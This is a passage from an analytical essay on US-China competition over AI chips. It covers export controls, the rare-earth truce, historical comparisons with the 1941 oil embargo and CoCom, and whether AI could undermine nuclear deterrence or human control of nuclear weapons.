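TSMC's chip plants in Taiwan would be of little use to an invader. They depend on machines from the Netherlands, chemicals from Japan, and software and equipment from the United States, as well as a constant supply of spare parts and thousands of engineers who know how to run them. In 2022 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told CNN that an invasion would leave the plants inoperable because they rely on real-time connections with Europe, Japan and America. An invader would probably lose those connections and supplies, along with many of the staff. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Dutch manufacturer,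 ASML, could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan. In 2021 the scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan deter an attack by threatening to destroy the plants itself.

Oil wells are also vulnerable to sabotage, and the Dutch damaged many of theirs before they surrendered. But Japanese engineers had many working again within months. Japan had more trouble getting the oil home, since American submarines later sank most of its tankers. China could ship chips easily but would find it very hard to restart the plants.

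China could have a reason to disrupt TSMC's plants even if it could not use them. The technology analyst Ben Thompson has argued that if China cannot buy TSMC's best chips, it has less to lose if they disappear. Suppose that losing the plants would do China 20 units of harm if it could buy from them freely, but only 5 if it could not, and that China counts the damage to American AI as a gain of 15. The controls would then change China's outcome from losing the plants from a net loss of 5 to a net gain of 10.

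The controls do have this drawback, but it is easy to exaggerate. Chinese manufacturers still buy many Taiwanese chips that the controls do not cover, for phones, cars and other electronics. The deaths, sanctions and lost trade from a war would also be far larger than any gain from damaging the plants, so the controls would affect the decision only if China was already close to attacking. They could matter more to a decision about a smaller measure, such as a blockade of Taiwan, because China might worry less about interrupting chip shipments that mostly go to its rival. China should gain less from disrupting Taiwan's production as TSMC opens more advanced plants in Arizona, though that could also give China a reason to act before those plants are ready.

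### Rare earths and the chances of a deal

Japan could do little to hurt the American economy in return, whereas China controls most of the world's processing of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, electronics and weapons. In April 2025 it began to require licences to export several of them, and the resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe, according to Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*. That October, China announced much broader controls that covered some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, an approach the United States had long used for chips.

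Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce a few weeks later. China suspended the October controls but kept the April licensing system for seven rare earths, including two that manufacturers need for missile magnets, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In some ways rare earths resemble oil more than chips do. A missile's magnets are destroyed when it explodes, so a country at war has to keep replacing them. Copeland's theory therefore applies to the United States as well. But the United States is trying to reduce its dependence by funding domestic mines, and in 2025 the Pentagon bought a large stake in the owner of the Mountain Pass mine in California.

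Trump and Xi have kept talking. They met in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and Ganglani expected them to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December. According to Open Magazine's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), the Washington summit extended the truce and launched talks on AI. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that both men were warm in Shenzhen but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

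Events in November suggest that the truce can survive some pressure. On 9 November China extended its suspension of the October controls by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A week later, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States announced its new chip rule. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction", but the summit went ahead. China then extended a separate suspension of controls on other minerals until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

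These extensions are short, and either side could let the truce lapse on 10 January. They still compare well with November 1941, when the United States considered proposing a three-month truce but decided against it. Xi may also have good reason to continue the truce, since analysts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought he had gained more from the year's summits than Trump had.

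The truce could fail if Congress took away the president's power to bargain. McGuire expects Congress to pass three measures by the end of 2026. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would write into law, for at least 18 months, restrictions on sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips. Another, the MATCH Act, would ban exports of a type of ASML machine that China can still buy. A law would constrain Trump more than Roosevelt's officials constrained Roosevelt when they made it difficult for him to resume oil sales.

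### The Cold War controls

The United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc for more than 40 years without a war between the two sides. They coordinated the restrictions through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which operated from 1950 to 1994. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and its members decided unanimously which goods to restrict. The restricted goods included weapons, nuclear equipment, and dual-use goods such as computers and machine tools.

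In *Economic Containment* (1992), Michael Mastanduno distinguishes economic warfare, which aims to weaken a rival's whole economy, from a strategic embargo, which covers only goods that would directly help its armed forces. He argues that CoCom began with economic warfare and moved to a strategic embargo in the mid-1950s. The chip controls fall between the two because they cover a narrow range of goods but, since 2022, have mostly applied to civilian and military buyers alike.

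The Soviet Union coped with the export controls by stealing, copying and making do. In the late 1960s its leaders decided to base a new family of computers on IBM's System/360, and Soviet computing stayed years behind. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools for shaping submarine propellers, with computer controls from Norway's Kongsberg. The scandal led to angry hearings in Congress, much as the Megaspeed case has.

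Allies also disagreed about how far to go. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and he gave up within months. American lawmakers who want to make the Netherlands and Japan match American controls on chipmaking equipment could meet similar resistance.

The table compares the three cases.

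| Condition | Japan, 1941 | Soviet bloc under CoCom | China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital need | Fuel for a war already under way | Better computers and machine tools | Faster progress in AI |
| No substitute | None except by conquest | Copies, stolen designs and older technology | Weaker domestic chips, smuggling |
| Running clock | 18 to 24 months of oil | None | No fixed date, but a lag that could become more worrying |
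| Target worth seizing | Dutch oilfields | None | Taiwan's plants, probably useless after an invasion |
| No acceptable deal | Talks failed over China and Indochina | Limited trade, with periods of relaxation | Short truces, renewed so far |

The chip controls resemble CoCom much more than they resemble the oil embargo. CoCom also aimed to keep a rival behind in technology, and it also leaked. China was itself subject to CoCom. After it entered the Korean War, the allies restricted its trade more tightly than the Soviet Union's, until Britain dropped the stricter rules in 1957. China turned to the Soviet Union for machinery and did not attack anyone to get the goods it lacked.

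The comparison with CoCom is only partly reassuring, because the Soviet Union traded little with the West when those controls began and expected little more. Chinese companies had bought American chips freely for decades, so the 2022 controls were a much bigger shock. Nuclear weapons may also have done more than the nature of the controls to prevent war during the Cold War.

China's closest equivalent to Japan's dependence on imported oil in 1941 is its own dependence on imported oil. China imports roughly 70 percent of the oil it uses, most of it by sea. If the US Navy stopped tankers bound for China during a crisis over Taiwan, China would be short of a vital resource and have limited time to act before its stocks ran down. No shortage of chips could create the same urgency, although China could still get some oil overland from Russia and Central Asia.

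## Whether nuclear deterrence still keeps a race short of war

After Pearl Harbor, the United States fought for almost three years before it held islands from which it could regularly bomb Tokyo. Today the United States and China could each destroy the other's largest cities within about an hour, without winning a battle first and regardless of which had the better AI. This reduces the risk of war by every route discussed so far, because a government that fears decline, an embargo or a rival's breakthrough has much less reason to attack if it could lose its cities in return. If AI let a state escape retaliation, the risk would rise on all of those routes at once.

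James Fearon's 1995 paper explained why rising states cannot credibly promise restraint. In his chapter for Perry World House, he argues that AI of any kind, from today's models to superintelligence, is unlikely to undermine nuclear deterrence.

### Fearon's argument

Fearon starts from Thomas Schelling's point in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them against an enemy's population without first defeating its armed forces. A state with a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack, can do this even when losing on the battlefield.

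A larger army or economy is therefore much less useful for conquest. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny. Fearon thinks that in the pre-nuclear world it would have been helpless against a determined major power unless another major power was its ally. Its nuclear weapons now make an invasion far too risky, and the United States, with thousands more warheads, has not been able to make it give them up. Even very rapid economic growth from AI would not change this. But nobody invaded North Korea between the 1953 armistice and its first nuclear test in 2006 either, which weakens the example. It already had a Chinese ally and enough artillery to devastate Seoul.

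Nuclear powers can still have serious conflicts. Fearon compares conventional wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose that winning a crisis is worth V to a state, backing down is worth 0, and a nuclear war would cost it N. It should hold out as long as the risk of war is below

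V / (V + N).

If control of Taiwan is worth 20 to China and 10 to the United States, and each would lose 200 in a nuclear war, China will accept up to a 9.1 percent risk of nuclear war and the United States only 4.8 percent. The United States therefore backs down first, even if it has the better navy. The formula does not include the size of a country's economy or the quality of its AI, so AI affects the result only if it changes how much a country would lose in a nuclear war.

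To undo nuclear deterrence, AI would have to make possible either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence. Fearon thinks a disarming strike is unlikely because an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same time. If there are 100 targets and each attack works 99 percent of the time, the chance that all of them work is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. If each attack works 99.9 percent of the time, the chance rises to 90 percent, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of retaliation. The attacker also could not be sure how reliable its attacks would be, because it could never rehearse them against the real enemy. Ruling out a 1 percent chance of failure would take about 300 successes in a row.

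The defender can also make the attacker's task harder. It can build decoys and move its launchers according to coin tosses, which no AI could predict. It can keep its command systems physically separate from outside networks. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, they could hide in Lake Superior or Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies cannot go.

Fearon admits that none of this would help against an AI that could control people's minds, including those of a country's leaders. Rendall and colleagues suggest that guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies that if we assume AI could have any power consistent with physics, racing to build it makes no sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. This is a good argument against racing, but it does not show that such an AI is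 impossible.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues worry that AI could find and destroy submarines and mobile launchers. History gives them some support. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green show in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that during the Cold War the United States became much better at tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles than most people realised. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate missiles have made nuclear forces everywhere easier to destroy. They estimate that the chance of an American submarine-launched warhead destroying a hardened silo rose from 9 percent in 1985 to 80 percent in 2017.

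AI could help an attacker most by analysing sensor data faster. Suppose a mobile launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a warhead destroys launchers within three kilometres. If the warhead arrives 30 minutes after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, and covering that circle would take at least 44 warheads. If the delay is ten minutes, the area is a ninth as large and covering it would take at least five. But a missile takes about half an hour to fly from the United States to China, so to get the delay down to ten minutes the attacker would need to launch from much closer or redirect the warhead in flight.

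The 1991 Gulf War shows how hard it is to find and destroy mobile missiles. American and allied aircraft flew more than a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scuds, and the US Air Force's own survey could not confirm that they destroyed a single launcher. Some of the targets they hit were decoys. Sensors have improved greatly since then, but China can hide its launchers in mountains and thousands of kilometres of tunnels, whereas Iraq had to hide its launchers in flat, open desert.

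Fearon relies here on Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Geist argues that a disarming strike requires sensor fusion (combining data from many sensors into one reliable picture), and that this problem may be too complex for any computer, even a quantum one. Defenders can make it harder with more decoys and AI-assisted deception.

The argument from complexity is less secure than the argument from deception. Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by relying on unproven assumptions, and an attacker might manage with a good approximation. But no computer can recover information the sensors never collected. If a real launcher and a decoy look the same to every sensor, even a more intelligent analyst has to guess, and ten decoys for each launcher make the attacker's job about 11 times as large.

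Timing is a more serious difficulty for Fearon. He expects defenders to respond to new threats, but a submarine takes many years to design and build, while an AI model can improve within weeks. A state that has not yet caught up could quickly send more launchers out of their bases or keep bombers in the air, but this makes accidents more likely.

### Attacks on command systems

An attacker might not need to find every weapon if it could stop the order to fire. The calculation for 100 targets holds only if attacks fail independently, but one flaw in shared software could disable every launcher at once. Fearon replies that a cyberattack on communications would wear off, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. He recommends stricter air-gapping and printed tables of random codes.

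Air gaps are not completely reliable. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, reached a plant that was not connected to the internet, probably on a USB drive. Submarines and mobile launchers also have to receive orders by radio. Britain addresses this by giving each submarine commander a handwritten letter from the prime minister, with instructions to follow if the government has been destroyed. Hackers cannot alter the letter, but the system requires letting officers at sea launch on their own, which a government that worries about its officers' loyalty might not accept.

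Hacking could be dangerous even if it worked only partly. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay point out in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017) that a state that has secretly broken into its rival's command system cannot reveal this without losing the advantage, because the rival would fix the flaw. In Fearon's auction, both states would then bid high and expect the other to back down, the hacker because it expected little retaliation and the victim because it did not know about the break-in.

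### Missile defence

Fearon thinks a near-perfect defence is even less likely than a disarming first strike, because an attacker has so many ways around such a defence. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel partly in orbit can change course unpredictably. Russia developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean, partly because it feared American missile defences. A state could also smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon points out that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

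But a state could combine a partly successful first strike with a partly successful defence. The table shows how many of the victim's 600 warheads would get through on average if it fired all those that survived the strike.

| First strike destroys | Defence stops 50% | Defence stops 90% | Defence stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 60 | 6 |
| 90% | 30 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 99% | 3 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

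Fearon's conclusion mostly holds under this test. Even if an average of 0.6 warheads get through, the chance that at least one does is about 45 percent, and the loss of one large city would be the worst disaster in American history. The attacker would also have to trust two systems it had never tested together.

Partial protection could still give a state more leverage. In the earlier example, the United States would back down over Taiwan once the risk of war passed 4.8 percent. If AI cut the expected US damage in a nuclear war from 200 to 80, the United States would accept a risk of up to 11.1 percent, more than China would. Fearon could reply that a president who expects to lose ten cities will be almost as cautious as one who expects to lose 25. That seems right for most presidents, but it is a claim about psychology rather than technology.

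### Fear in a crisis

The Perry World House editors object to Fearon's argument by applying Mueller's point that leaders' beliefs matter more than the facts. Even if a disarming strike is unrealistic, a state might attack first if it thinks its rival will soon be able to launch one. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that unjustified fears could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

Suppose that a state would lose 100 if its rival struck first, 90 if it struck first itself, and nothing if neither struck. It should strike only if it is more than 90 percent sure that its rival is about to. If it comes to believe, rightly or wrongly, that AI would limit its losses from striking first to 40, the threshold falls to 40 percent. The rival may know this and become more afraid of being attacked, which gives the first state more reason to fear that the rival will strike.

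Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* adds that wars often start when an aggressor thinks a new technology will bring quick victory. Germany trusted its railways in 1914, and the United States trusted precision weapons in Iraq in 2003. AI might similarly seem to offer a way to kill or cut off an enemy's leaders before they could respond. These cases are good evidence that leaders overestimate new weapons, but weaker evidence about a war between the United States and China, because neither Germany's enemies in 1914 nor Iraq in 2003 had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

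Fearon accepts much of this objection. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and that fear in an intense crisis is a greater danger. He also admits that measures to restore deterrence could create new risks. For example, a state worried about hacking could program its missiles before launch so that they needed no further contact, but then it could not call them back. A bomb hidden in a rival's city might deter an attack, but it could also go off by accident. American officials have said for several years that China is moving towards a policy of launching its missiles on warning of an attack. This would protect missiles in silos but leave China's leaders only minutes to recognise a false alarm.

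### What deterrence does not prevent

Nuclear powers still fight limited wars, as India and Pakistan did at Kargil. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes Indian strikes deep inside Pakistan during a conflict of several days in May 2025. The Ukrainian drones that Fearon mentions damaged nuclear-capable Russian bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. An attack can therefore hit part of a nuclear force without provoking nuclear retaliation.

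Cyberattacks and sabotage, including against AI facilities, also remain possible, because nobody would believe a threat to destroy a city over a broken data centre. Nuclear deterrence does not work well against terrorists either, and Fearon thinks that AI's greatest threat to security may be that it helps individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

Taiwan is the most dangerous case, because both states might think the other would back down. Fearon lists it with Berlin, Cuba and Kashmir as an issue that could drive the bidding high. China probably cares more about the island, but each government can only guess how much the other cares. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Donald Trump told Xi Jinping in November 2026 that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. American governments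 have long held that position, but a Chinese official could take Trump's restating it at a summit as a sign that the United States would bid low.

The Pentagon seems to be preparing for this kind of bidding. Arms Control Association (2026) reports that the Pentagon is planning new guidance with more emphasis on tactical nuclear weapons and limited options. A president with small nuclear options could raise the risk step by step instead of choosing between surrender and a full-scale attack. This makes American threats more believable but also makes the first use of a nuclear weapon easier to contemplate.

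Fearon thinks AI could improve targeting and so help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he expects AI to favour defenders overall, because attackers have to move in the open, where better surveillance exposes them. If each side had spies throughout the other's networks, each might doubt that its own complicated plans would work, which would make war slightly less likely.

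### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system showed five American missiles approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. He was right, and people who argue for keeping humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons usually cite his case.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that this was not a formal agreement. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects similar statements that each government has since made on its own. Congress's defence act for fiscal 2025 made it American policy that AI should not compromise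 the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. China said in a white paper in November 2025 that all relevant weapons should be under human control. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases when informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions.

The American promise covers more than the 2024 statement does, because it includes the information a president would act on. This matters because a president who decides alone, but relies on an AI system's report that missiles are coming, controls the decision only in a narrow sense. Petrov could dismiss his computer's warning because he had reasons of his own to doubt it.

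The most recent understanding is vaguer. The day after Trump and Xi's Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks AsiaOne reported (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua reported Xi as saying that AI should always remain under human control, but its account did not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

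These promises require leaders to give up little, since few want to let a machine start a nuclear war. The News International's *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*, a report on SIPRI's latest yearbook, describes AI's role in nuclear command as probably limited to support tasks such as maintenance and monitoring. The promises are also hard to check, for the same reasons that put AI in the dead zone for arms control. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) adds that states have not agreed on what terms such as "human control" mean. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers were not holding talks as of July 2026 on how to put the principle into practice.

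A state that fears a disarming strike has the strongest reason to break its promise of human control over nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "dead hand", to ensure it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues think such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. If AI makes China or the United States less confident in its ability to retaliate, that country's promise will also be harder to rely on.

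### China's nuclear build-up

The United States and China are also competing in nuclear weapons, which outsiders can count. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads, while *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reports SIPRI's estimate of 620. The United States has about six times as many. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Hui Zhang, 2026) notes that China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 and that the Pentagon expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. To grow from 620 warheads at the start of 2026 to 1,000 four years later, the arsenal would have to expand by almost 13 percent a year.

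That is faster than the 10 percent Wallace used to identify arms races, although he was measuring military budgets. The American stockpile is not growing nearly as fast, so the buildup is one-sided so far, but this could change. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball 2026) describes the United States, China and Russia as all upgrading their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence. Trump said he had discussed nuclear arms control with Xi in Beijing in May, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, but no agreement has followed.

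Zhang's Chinese sources suggest that the size of China's arsenal has followed its leaders' judgment of who their main adversary is, which was once the Soviet Union and is now the United States. Many people in Washington think instead that China is rushing to build as many warheads as the United States has. The two explanations predict different stopping points. A state that wants parity will keep building until it has thousands of warheads, while one that wants to be sure of retaliating will stop once it thinks enough of them would survive a first strike. How many it needs for that depends partly on American missile defences and on how well AI can find launchers, so progress in either could lead China to build more.

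By Fearon's reasoning, a larger Chinese arsenal makes the balance more stable in one way, because it makes a disarming strike even less plausible. If an American first strike destroyed 99 percent of 600 warheads, six would survive, compared with ten out of 1,000. But where China puts its warheads matters more than how many it has. Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* reports that by January 2026 China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three silo fields in northern China. Satellites can see the silos, so an attacker knows exactly where they are. In a crisis, China's leaders would therefore have more reason to launch those missiles quickly than those on submarines, which can wait.
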